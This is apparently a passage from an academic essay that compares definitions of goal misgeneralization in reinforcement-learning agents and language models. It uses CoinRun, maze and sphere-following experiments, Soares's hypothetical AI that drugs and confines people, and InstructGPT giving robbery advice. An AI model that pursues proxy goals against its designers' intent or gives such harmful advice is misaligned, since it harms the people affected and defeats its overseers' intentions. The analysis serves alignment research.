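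Their main example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order that changes every episode. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and can observe the rewards it has received. During training, it sometimes has a partner bot that visits the spheres in the right order and may disappear partway through. The agent learns to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot has gone. Other researchers had trained this agent for a different purpose, so nobody designed it to fail.

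In the test, the partner is a bot that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent keeps following it and is penalized repeatedly, even though it can observe the penalties. It does far worse than a policy that moves at random. But it still gets around the obstacles and imitates its partner closely, so Shah and colleagues say its goal is to follow the partner.

When they instead flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. They count this as a capability failure. It is also less harmful, because an agent that does nothing avoids most of the penalties.

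These two cases are intuitively clear, but they fit the definition less neatly than they seem to. Shah and colleagues list moving around the world and imitating another agent as the agent's capabilities. With a misleading partner, the agent would also have to work out the order by trial and error. If quick tuning couldn't bring out that skill, the agent wouldn't be capable of the intended task, and the definition would exclude their main example.

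The agent with the flipped view poses the opposite problem, because it meets all three conditions if they are taken literally. A little further training might well teach it to cope with an upside-down image, which would make it capable of the intended task. It isn't consistent with the intended goal, and it performs the task "stay near the top of the map" very well. Shah and colleagues avoid such cases when choosing their examples by asking for a "non-trivial task" on which the policy is nearly optimal. They don't define "non-trivial", so the definition still has the difficulty that every behaviour fits some objective. The mixtures at least include a prior and a rival description, which can be used to reject such objectives.

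### Partial failures and tasks without agents

In several other examples, performing a task well is a matter of degree. In one game, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and picks up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

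The agent collected fewer shields than one that always preferred them would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields". The training data contained enough information to tell these goals apart, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but an agent with the wrong goal still did well enough in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw the monsters disappear and learned to stop collecting shields.

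Unlike the mixtures, the definition also applies outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two letters standing for numbers, in which the model asks for the value of each letter before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

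The short rule "ask a question first" predicts the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Shah and colleagues also describe a well-known classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, as having the goal of detecting snow. This description adds little when compared with one that doesn't mention a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition covers more systems than that of Langosco and colleagues because it doesn't require the system to be an agent.

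Both definitions also depend on knowing what the training feedback rewarded. Shah and colleagues consider InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery shop. The model may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. In that case the feedback was at fault, and the advice wouldn't be an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

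### A policy too weak for the intended task

The two definitions differ on a policy that cannot do what its designers want but is good at something else. Suppose the test levels of CoinRun put the coin on a high ledge, and reaching it takes a jump that the network never learned and couldn't learn quickly. The agent runs expertly to the end of the level. Its reward is low and it looks like an agent, so Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, and they present this as an advantage of their definition.

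| Behaviour in the test setting | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs past a coin it could easily collect | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Runs to the end when the coin is out of reach | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
| Asks what 6 is before adding 6 and 2 | Probably not, because a simple rule predicts it | Goal misgeneralization |
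| Moves at random | Capability failure | Capability failure |

The last two verdicts in the middle column assume that someone chooses suitable classes of goals and devices.

Shah and colleagues are right that the wrong goal didn't cause the failure on the high ledge, since an agent that wanted the coin would have failed too. But their verdict can leave a wrong goal unnoticed. Ngo and colleagues use the example of a policy that plans using a model of the world and a model of reward to explain why the distinction matters. Improving the policy's model of the world should make it more competent, but if its model of reward is systematically biased, this could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

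An engineer who taught the CoinRun agent the missing jump might therefore find that it still ran past the coin. The stricter definition is better for finding out why a policy failed on a particular test, but knowing that the weak policy already seems to be pursuing a different goal is more useful for predicting what a more skilful version would do.

### Later definitions

Armstrong and colleagues use optimal policies in place of mixtures and tasks. Write $\pi_R$ for a policy that maximises the intended reward $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is another reward $R'$ such that

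$$\pi\approx\pi_{R'}\approx\pi_R\ \text{ in training},\qquad \pi\approx\pi_{R'}\not\approx\pi_R\ \text{ in the test}.$$

This adds two requirements that the formal definition of Langosco and colleagues lacks. The policy must do well in training, and the same objective $R'$ must explain its behaviour both before and after the shift.

However, the definition accepts any $R'$, including the reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ does. Suppose a policy collects the coin on every training level but freezes when the coin is anywhere else. It is optimal for that reward in both settings and differs from $\pi_R$ only in the test, so it meets the definition, even though freezing is a capability failure. Armstrong and colleagues write that the agent must "continue to act capably", but their formula doesn't include this requirement.

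In practice they compared only two rewards, one that corresponded to reaching the end and one that corresponded to getting the coin. Their software generated both automatically from images of the test levels, without any reward information, and a person picked the second. After further training with it, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. The algorithm is proprietary, and the evidence comes from this one game.

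*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines the distribution shift instead of the policy's goal. It starts with a true goal and a proxy goal and sorts levels into two kinds. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible result for the true goal by more than $C$. The dangerous shift is from training with a small share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels to deployment with a larger share $\beta$.

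They then prove that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy even if $\alpha$ isn't zero. Suppose results lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training that only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average may stop at this policy. In deployment the policy can lose more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha=0.02$, $\varepsilon=0.03$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, for example, it loses at most 0.02 in training but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

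Their remedy is to minimise the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the policy's result and the best possible one, while an adversary chooses the levels. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible result on any mix of levels the adversary can choose.

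Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three games with simulated mice in mazes. With ordinary training, goal misgeneralization persisted in two of the games until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent it. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and Langosco and colleagues hadn't tried smaller non-zero shares there. Methods that select high-regret levels usually needed fewer distinguishing levels, but in the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of regret were unreliable.

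Researchers using this approach name the proxy beforehand, so they don't have to infer the policy's goal. But the theorem applies to any proxy, even one that rewards the mouse for standing still whenever the cheese is not in the corner. It therefore also covers some capability failures.

A more recent definition comes from work on getting AI systems to report honestly what they know. In Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every possible distribution shift, so it can adapt when it learns that something has changed. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it meets two conditions:

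1. On every training distribution, its policy is optimal for the training objective $U$.
2. On the new distributions, its policies are optimal for some other objective $\tilde U$ but very bad for $U$.

Unlike the definition of Armstrong and colleagues, this one doesn't explicitly require $\tilde U$ to explain the agent's behaviour in training. It also requires the policies to be optimal, not just better predicted by a goal than by a device. The CoinRun agent sometimes dies, so strictly speaking it would fail both conditions.

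But unless $\tilde U$ is restricted, every policy meets this standard, because every policy is optimal for a constant objective. An agent that does perfectly in training and behaves randomly afterwards would qualify. Friedl and colleagues rule out constant objectives in the theorem they build on this definition. The theorem assumes that $\tilde U$ has exactly the same optimal policies as $U$ in training, but that its optimal policies are all very bad for $U$ under some other distribution. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that goes on to optimise $\tilde U$.

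They give a natural example of two such objectives. An engineer trains a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and all the engineer's labels are right. The system could learn to give the correct label or to give the label the engineer would give. Both objectives earn a perfect score in training, but they lead to different labels for code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

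## Whether a goal defined by prediction can be misgeneralized

In the caption to a picture of CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues write that the agent's ability to get through levels generalizes, "but its goal of collecting coins does not". This assumes that the agent had the goal of collecting coins to begin with. If a goal is whatever best predicts a policy's behaviour, there is a simple argument that it never did:

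1. A policy's goal is the objective that best predicts its behaviour.
2. Nobody changes the policy after training, so it would respond to any given situation exactly as it would have before.
3. The same behaviour has the same best predictor, so the policy's goal is the same before and after the distribution shift.
4. An observer who said in training that the agent wanted the coin was therefore wrong about its goal. When the coin moved, the observer found out, but nothing happened to the goal.

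Step 2 holds for a network with frozen weights, as in CoinRun. It also holds for an agent with a memory, even though the agent may act differently after a surprise, because a policy maps whole histories of observations to actions. It fails for systems that keep learning while in use, because further training can change their goals.

Whether step 3 holds depends on which behaviour the goal has to predict.

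### Three scopes

The argument works if the goal has to predict everything the policy would do, including on levels it never encounters. "Reach the end" predicts the CoinRun agent's moves as well as "get the coin" does on the training levels, and much better on other levels, so by this standard reaching the end was the agent's goal even during training.

The objective "get the coin while it is at the end of the level, and otherwise reach the end" favours the same moves as "reach the end" on every possible level, so there is no reason to count it as a different goal. Describing the agent's goal this way therefore doesn't show that the goal changed. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under a certain number of minutes. Watching enough matches might settle the tennis case,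 but no level of CoinRun could distinguish the two descriptions of the agent.

An observer who takes all behaviour into account must also decide how much each kind of situation counts. In CoinRun this hardly matters, because the two objectives tie exactly on the training levels, and even a small weight on the other levels breaks the tie. It matters more when the proxy is imperfect, as in the game with keys and chests. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "open chests" correctly predicts 95 per cent of an agent's moves on levels like those in training and 35 per cent on levels with too many keys, while "collect keys" predicts 90 per cent on both. If a share $q$ of the situations has too many keys, the two objectives are equally accurate when

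$$0.95(1-q)+0.35q=0.90,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac1{12}.$$

The agent's goal is opening chests below one situation in twelve and collecting keys above that. The argument still holds as long as the observer keeps the same weights throughout. But if the observer uses the training mix of levels and then the test mix, the goal can change even though the policy doesn't.

Now suppose the goal only has to predict behaviour in training. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" predict that behaviour equally well, so the prior decides between them. If it favours the coin, getting the coin is the agent's goal and remains so after the shift, because nothing that happens later can alter how the agent behaved in training. When the agent runs past the coin, it has therefore failed at its own goal, not switched to another. This looks like a capability failure, but an odd one, since the agent still jumps gaps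 and avoids enemies competently. If the prior had favoured "reach the end", the same run would have been a success at the agent's own goal.

The remaining option, which is closest to the definitions from 2022, is to define a separate goal for each setting. Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability of each behavioural objective from the policy's paths in the test environment, and Shah and colleagues ask which goals the behaviour is consistent with in a given setting. A policy can then acquire a new goal without itself changing. If the observer always names a single goal, this has a strange consequence: an engineer who alternated the two kinds of CoinRun level would make the agent's goal alternate between the coin and the end of the level, while the weights stayed the same. Shah and colleagues avoid this because they let a policy be consistent with several goals at once.

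The table summarises the three scopes for an observer whose prior favours the coin.

| Behaviour the goal has to predict | Goal in training | Goal after the coin moves | How the failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the policy would do | Reach the end | Reach the end | An unintended goal that was there from the start |
| Training behaviour only | Get the coin | Get the coin | The agent fails at its own goal |
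| Each setting separately | Get the coin | Reach the end | A change of goal with no change in the policy |

### How ten steps overturn a prior

An agent on a grid has four possible moves. During training, a coin is always on the same square, so the same moves are best for both "go to the coin" and "go to the fixed spot", and the agent's training behaviour doesn't change an observer's prior odds between the two goals. If describing the coin takes ten bits fewer than describing the spot, a simplicity prior favours the coin by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

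Someone then moves the coin, and the agent takes ten steps straight to the old spot. At each step, one move is best for the spot and a different one is best for the coin. The formula of Orseau and colleagues, which averages over all error rates, gives the ten test steps these probabilities:

$$P(\text{path}\mid\text{spot})=\frac1{11},\qquad P(\text{path}\mid\text{coin})=\frac1{11}\cdot\left(\frac13\right)^{10}.$$

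The ratio between them is $3^{10}=59{,}049$, which changes the observer's odds from 1,024 to 1 for the coin to $59{,}049/1{,}024$, or about 58 to 1, for the spot.

The factor of 1/11 is the same for both goals because the formula allows for an agent that always makes mistakes. The shift comes entirely from the direction of the mistakes. If the agent's goal were the coin, it would have three wrong moves to choose from at each step, and it would have to pick the one that led towards the old spot ten times in a row.

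After six steps, the odds still favour the coin by 1,024 to 729. After seven, they favour the spot by 2,187 to 1,024. An observer who always reported the most probable goal would announce a change of goal at the seventh step. Another observer, whose prior favoured the coin by 20 bits, would announce it at the thirteenth, and one who started with even odds would announce it at the first. The timing depends on how strongly each observer favoured the coin beforehand, not on a change in the policy's goal, since the policy is the same throughout.

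The calculation treats the agent's error rate in the test as unknown, regardless of its performance in training. If the observer instead assumes the same error rate throughout and has seen 100 perfect steps in training, mistakes become very unlikely. The first test step then shifts the odds by a factor of 303 and the second by 153. Their product, 46,359, is enough to overturn the prior. How quickly an observer attributes the behaviour to the agent's goal rather than to mistakes therefore depends on how far they expect skill to carry over from training.

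### Departing from what the designers intended

The argument shows that the policy's goal stays the same, but "misgeneralization" can still be the right word. When a classifier labels a husky as a wolf, we say it misclassified the husky because the label isn't what its designers wanted, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Similarly, "misgeneralization" can mean that a policy departs from what its designers intended.

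On this reading, training does the generalizing. It starts with rewards on a limited set of levels and produces a policy that acts on all levels, and the policy's goal may not be the one the designers intended.

Researchers often judge misgeneralization by what the designers wanted. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah and colleagues write that the system's goal "does not generalise as desired". Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that trained on yellow lines and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They call this goal misgeneralization *if* the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. The same network would be a success for a designer who wanted it to find yellow things. This usage fits the predictive definition, since the agent can have had the unintended goal from the start. But Langosco and colleagues also say that the agent's goal of collecting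 coins fails to generalize, which is incompatible with the definition because only the designers had that goal.

Brown and Young use the neutral term "goal generalisation" for the broader question of how training determines what an agent pursues in new situations. They found that an agent's preferences depend on more than its latest training objective. When they trained agents to find one object and then another, the agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even if the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature less. Reversing the order of the two stages could lead to quite different preferences. An agent that still goes to objects from its first stage is following the first objective but departing from the second, so whether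 it has misgeneralized depends on whether its designers wanted the second stage to replace the first.

This reply works only if the intention covers the new situation. In CoinRun it does, because it is clear what collecting a coin in the middle of a level means. Other training objectives are harder to extend. One reader of an essay by Nate Soares, discussed below, points out that "predict the next token in this human-generated text" has no clear meaning beyond text that humans have produced, so there is no perfect generalization for a model to fall short of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward for the true goal is available on the levels that distinguish it from the proxy, but they acknowledge that in practice designers may specify the reward wrongly in such unusual cases.

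### Soares's objection

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to the term because he thinks it runs together two different failures. He imagines two AIs that behave alike in training, where they tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles:

- *A wrong concept of happiness.* This AI cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from theirs in extreme cases. Once it is more capable, it shuts each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates.
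- *A balance of other goals.* This AI never tried to make people happy. It had a mixture of other desires, such as for energy and memory, which happened to produce helpful behaviour in training. Deployment upsets the balance, and the AI spends most of the universe's resources on things that involve little happiness.

Soares finds "misgeneralization" misleading for both AIs, but especially for the one with a balance of goals. He compares it to a primate that becomes smarter and invents condoms. Evolution selected the primate's ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on their genes), but the primate never had that concept as a goal, so it couldn't have extended the concept wrongly. Langosco and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralization with almost the same example, humans who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They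 disagree with Soares about whether "misgeneralization" fits such cases, not about what primates want.

Soares cares about the word because he thinks the two failures need different solutions. To prevent the opiates, designers have to make the AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases. To prevent the other outcome, they have to get the AI to care about one particular concept and not a mixture that happens to balance. He worries that people who confuse these problems will expect both to disappear as AIs get better at understanding human concepts, even though an AI could understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else.

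Soares's objection resembles the argument at the start of this section, since on both the system did not have the intended goal in training. But his objection is based on what the system represents and optimises internally, while the argument is based only on behaviour. On the predictive definition, the two AIs have different goals because they would act differently in deployment, even if no observer could tell them apart in training. Both AIs also become more capable. If this happens through further training, their policies change, so step 2 of the argument fails and their goals could change even on the predictive definition.

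### Replies to Soares

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares uses "generalization" to mean something an agent does in its own mind, while he uses it as a neutral description of an agent getting rewards in some situations and then acting in others. For Byrnes, the "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when a programmer says that her software did the wrong thing.

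Another commenter accepted this use of the word as possible but thought it suggested too strongly that some way of generalizing is naturally correct. He proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that someone dislikes but that isn't incorrect, though he worried people might read it as "malicious". Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a similar pair of terms from Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called a failure "benign" if the system stopped acting capably and "malign" if it capably pursued an unintended objective.

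The objection to "mis" has some merit, because the training data doesn't determine one correct continuation. A continuation is correct because the designers wanted it. Byrnes's reading is consistent with this, so the remaining question is whether readers will understand "misgeneralization" as he does.

A different defence in the same discussion starts from the predictive definition. On this view, the thing that misgeneralizes is the "behavioral goal", a goal that people can ascribe to a system to model its behaviour accurately. Several goals would model the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training, including getting the coin and getting to the right. Moving the coin shows that getting the coin doesn't always model the agent's behaviour, and this is the misgeneralization. The commenter compares the agent to the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow.

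This reply explains the experiment well, but it concedes the argument's main point. It describes a failure in people's *model* of the agent, which predicted the agent's behaviour in training but not in the test. The model "get to the right" predicted it in both, so an observer who had chosen that model would have seen no failure in the agent's behavioural goal. The defence therefore needs Byrnes's addition that the failed model is the one the designers wanted to be true.

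One co-author of the paper gave a narrower reply. He would blame the objective in the opiate case rather than call it goal misgeneralization, because an agent rewarded for making people happy does well by its training objective when it finds a strange way to do so. He would count the AI with a balance of goals as misgeneralization, because it does badly by the objective. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction in their paper, where a policy with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward and a misgeneralizing policy scores poorly. Another commenter observed that applying this test to Soares's example requires deciding whether people full of opiates are actually happy.

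The author also admitted that the paper's definition is "flawed in many ways". It treats the agent's goal as a reward function on the states of the training environment, but an agent with its own model of the world might care about things outside that environment. He also thought that applying a reward function beyond the training distribution was generally questionable. He knew of no alternative without similarly serious problems.

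Several readers doubted that Soares's two cases are different, because in both the AI pursued something that correlated with happiness in training but not later. One added that the difference between "one clean goal" and "a thousand shards of desire" depends on the concepts used to describe the AI. The predictive definition supports this point, because an objective that is one short phrase in one description language may be a long list in another. But Soares's distinction may still matter in practice, because an engineer correcting the AI needs to know which of its desires to change.

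### Breakdowns as successes at odd goals

The predictive definition also makes it hard to separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure. Any breakdown can count as success at some odd goal. For example, an agent that gets stuck could be described as having the goal of being stuck there. The argument at the start of this section gives no reason to reject such goals.

Suppose that after a distribution shift an agent presses "left" against a wall for 50 steps, though every other move would take it to a different square. The lengths in this table are invented. The last two descriptions each need about six bits of corrections, because the observer has to learn that the error rate is low.

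| Description | Bits to state it | Bits to correct its predictions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wants the coin but now moves at random | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Wants to stay on this square | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Presses "left" whatever happens | 55 | 6 | 61 |

The rule beats the odd goal by five bits, or 32 to 1, so the observer would call this a capability failure. In a language that described squares with ten bits fewer, the odd goal would win by the same margin, and the observer would call it goal misgeneralization. Another thousand steps of pressing "left" would not change either verdict, because both descriptions predict the same move. In cases like this, the prior determines how the observer classifies the failure.

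More varied behaviour can distinguish the goal from the rule. If someone moves the agent a few squares to the right, with a barrier between it and its old square, the goal predicts that the agent will go around the barrier, while the rule predicts that it will press "left" against it. The prior decides between the two only until someone runs such a test.

An observer can also redescribe success at an unintended goal as failure at the intended one. Suppose the agent from the ten-step example is in a corridor with the old spot at one end and the coin at the other, and has only two possible moves. If its goal is the coin, a step towards the spot is the only possible error. If the observer again gives the test its own unknown error rate, the ten steps have a probability of 1/11 under both goals. The odds stay at 1,024 to 1 for the coin, however long the corridor. The observer concludes that the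 agent's goal is still the coin but that it now errs at every step. To avoid this conclusion, the observer has to assume that the agent's skill carries over to the test, or at least that agents don't fail systematically.

When a system can't act at all, its failure provides no evidence about its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the mouse that looks for cheese with a stone. The stone can't move, so it does as well at getting cheese as it possibly could, and watching it can't show whether it wants the cheese. Similarly, if a distribution shift leaves a policy completely unable to act, its behaviour after the shift fits "it wants the coin" as well as it fits any other goal.

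Researchers deal with odd goals by deciding beforehand which ones to consider. Langosco and colleagues counted a CoinRun run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and got to the end of the level, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck. This amounts to a prior with only two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, and it classifies runs sensibly in that game. But they measured capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels with a moved coin, so an agent that died because the move confused it would appear in neither count.

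There are good reasons to choose a prior that excludes "be stuck in this place", so the distinction isn't arbitrary. But whether a policy has misgeneralized its goal still depends on two human choices. The designers' intention determines whether the goal is the wrong one, and the observer's prior determines whether the behaviour counts as pursuing a goal.

### Explaining behaviour by a summary of it

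Critics can object that a goal defined by prediction does not explain behaviour. Suppose we say that an agent ran past a coin because its goal was to reach the end of the level. Under this definition, that is its goal because it runs to the end of the level, past coins if necessary. The doctor in Molière's play gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

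The objection fails because an objective that explains observed behaviour also predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has tried, and these predictions can be wrong. For example, Brown and Young fitted scores to some of an agent's choices between objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about nine in ten of the remaining pairs. The training objective did not require this consistency, because in training the agents had only had a single object to look for.

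Brown and Young also tried to predict the choices from the agents' training alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, represents an agent's preferences by a few hidden variables. It simulates how these variables would change as the agent learned to get more reward in each stage of training, and uses their final values to predict which of two objects the agent will reach first, or whether it will reach neither. The simulation has a few settings, which are fitted to the choices of trained agents. They report that the method predicts well even for types of training it was not fitted to. The prediction doesn't use the choices of the agent whose behaviour is being predicted, so a goal predicted this way can't be just a summary of those choices.

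The reply works only if a goal covers more than the behaviour already seen. If each setting has its own goal, "reach the end" on levels with a moved coin only summarises what the agent does on those levels, and the objection still holds. If the goal has to fit only the training behaviour, "get the coin" may be the best fit and then make false predictions about everything else. Only a goal that covers all the policy's behaviour can both explain what the agent did and be tested on what it will do next. Defined this way, the agent's goal never changed, so anyone who wants goals to explain behaviour has to say that the CoinRun agent was never pursuing the coin.

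Better knowledge can still displace such an explanation. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* notes that people attributed the complexity of nature to an intelligent designer until they understood natural selection. Similarly, someone who knows that going right was always rewarded during the CoinRun agent's training can expect the agent to go right without first deciding what its goal is. They also have much less reason to start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the coin.

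## When behaviour and inner workings suggest different goals

Anyone with a copy of a network can study how it produces its actions as well as which actions it produces. Under the main rival to the predictive definition, a policy has a goal only if the network represents some outcome internally and uses that representation to choose actions. The two definitions often agree, but when they don't, an observer who knows everything about a policy's behaviour can still be wrong about its goal under the rival definition.

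### Goals that a network represents

Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, a policy has goals only if it chooses its behaviour by predicting outcomes. This definition is easiest to apply to PlaNet, a 2018 agent that learns three models. One estimates the current state of the world, another predicts the state that will follow an action, and the third predicts reward. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the expected reward, and refines its plan. If the reward model has learned to recognise certain outcomes reliably, those outcomes are the agent's goals.

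Most of the policies discussed so far are single networks with no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, but they say the extent to which existing networks do this is an open question. They considered a stricter definition that would require an internal reward or utility function over high-level outcomes, but decided against it because it is hard to specify what would qualify as one.

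The two criteria can give different answers when an objective predicts behaviour but the network doesn't represent it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from chess. A program that searches through possible continuations may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another that then threatens something. An opponent can use this pattern to anticipate its moves. But the program doesn't need to represent discovered attacks, because its search can find each one independently. Dennett made the same point about birds' wings. Smith and colleagues largely follow him, and say that an internal representation may be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary.

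Behaviour and inner workings can also suggest different goals when a network represents a goal that predicts its behaviour badly. An agent built like PlaNet might plan to get the coin but run straight past it, because its model of the world always places the coin at the right-hand end of the level. If an engineer corrected that error, someone who had examined the agent's models would expect it to go to the coin, but someone who had only seen it run to the end would have no particular reason to.

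### A table of every response

The hardest test for a purely behavioural criterion is a machine with almost no inner workings. Smith and colleagues adapt one from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviourism* (1981). Their machine has a table that stores a language model's response to every input, and it answers a question by looking up the input and printing the stored response.

In an earlier example, reversing the rules of tic-tac-toe distinguished a program that searches for the best move from one that looks up its moves in a table. That test worked because the table covered only the ordinary game. If the table also contained the right moves for the reversed game and every other variation, no experiment on behaviour could distinguish the two programs. The predictive definition must therefore give them the same goal. On the representational view, the lookup program has no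 goal, because looking up an entry doesn't involve predicting outcomes.

Nobody could build such a table. Smith and colleagues note that storing all of GPT-3's possible outputs would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even a small game-playing network would be out of reach. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours. With 256 levels for each colour, a table with one entry for every possible image would have

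$$256^{64\times64\times3}\approx10^{29{,}592}$$

entries. But the objection is to the definition, and a definition can give the wrong answer about an impossible machine. Smith and colleagues also point out that a real system could work partly by looking things up.

Appealing to simplicity doesn't help either. The table is enormous, but its shortest description is hardly longer than the network's, because a short program could fill it in by running the network on every image. "It goes to the top right corner" also compresses the table's behaviour as well as it compresses the network's.

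A defender of the predictive definition can accept that the table has the same goal as the network. The table's entries have a pattern because whatever filled them in had one, and anyone who assumes that the table has the goal will predict its next move correctly. This seems right as long as nobody alters the table or the network. But changing one entry in the table changes one response, whereas changing a part of the network that many responses depend on changes all of them. If "goal" is supposed to help an engineer predict the effect of such changes, the table and the network shouldn't count as having the same one.

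The table is also a difficult case for the view that a policy's inner workings define its goal. There is presumably no pattern in where the table stores its responses, so studying how it stores a thousand of them would reveal nothing about the next one, and all the useful evidence about the table is in its behaviour.

### The wall the CoinRun agent ran through

The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level after researchers moved its coin, has an internal quantity that looks like a goal. Its training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. During training, the actor learns to take actions that lead to higher estimates.

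Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped how much each part of the image affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

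On ordinary levels, an agent whose goal is to be at the end wall behaves like one whose goal is to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by making the wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An agent whose goal matched the critic's estimates would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. But the agent continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had a 3 per cent chance of stopping each time, the probability of seeing no stops would be only about 0.03.

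By the predictive definition, the policy's goal is moving right rather than being at the wall, because "reach the end", which predicted its behaviour on ordinary levels, now predicts the wrong action every time.

The critic's estimate is the only quantity in the agent that anyone has shown to rank situations from better to worse, but the trained agent doesn't use it when it acts. The estimate therefore doesn't make the wall the agent's goal on the representational view, because Ngo and colleagues require a policy to *select* its behaviour by predicting favoured outcomes. (A policy that used a learned value function to choose between plans would meet this requirement, but it would stop at the wall, so its behaviour would also suggest that the wall was its goal.) The wall is not the actor's present goal by either criterion, though by the representational one the actor may have no goal at all,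 since nobody has found one inside it.

The experiment therefore shows why it is important to check what a goal-like part of a system does before treating it as the system's goal. The critic's estimate still matters if training continues, because it would influence how the actor changes. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor can learn the wrong goal even from a critic that has learned the right values.

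### Cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues looked for goals inside another network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to control a mouse in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 region during training, but it could be anywhere in the new mazes.

The researchers recorded 5,239 runs in mazes where the mouse had to choose at some point between the way to the cheese and the way to the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Even after accounting for the number of steps to the cheese, the researchers found that the mouse was more likely to go for it when the straight-line distance from the decision point was shorter.

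Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Its behaviour alone also fits a single conditional goal, such as "get the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise go to the corner".

The network's activations provide some evidence about which description is better. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active around the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choices mainly by carrying the cheese's location.

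When Mini and colleagues set just one of 32,768 activations to a high value, in one of these channels, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Their control was only partial. The average probability per step of taking the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. The mouse would therefore follow a ten-step path without a detour about 1 per cent of the time with the single edit and 3 per cent with all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either kind of edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

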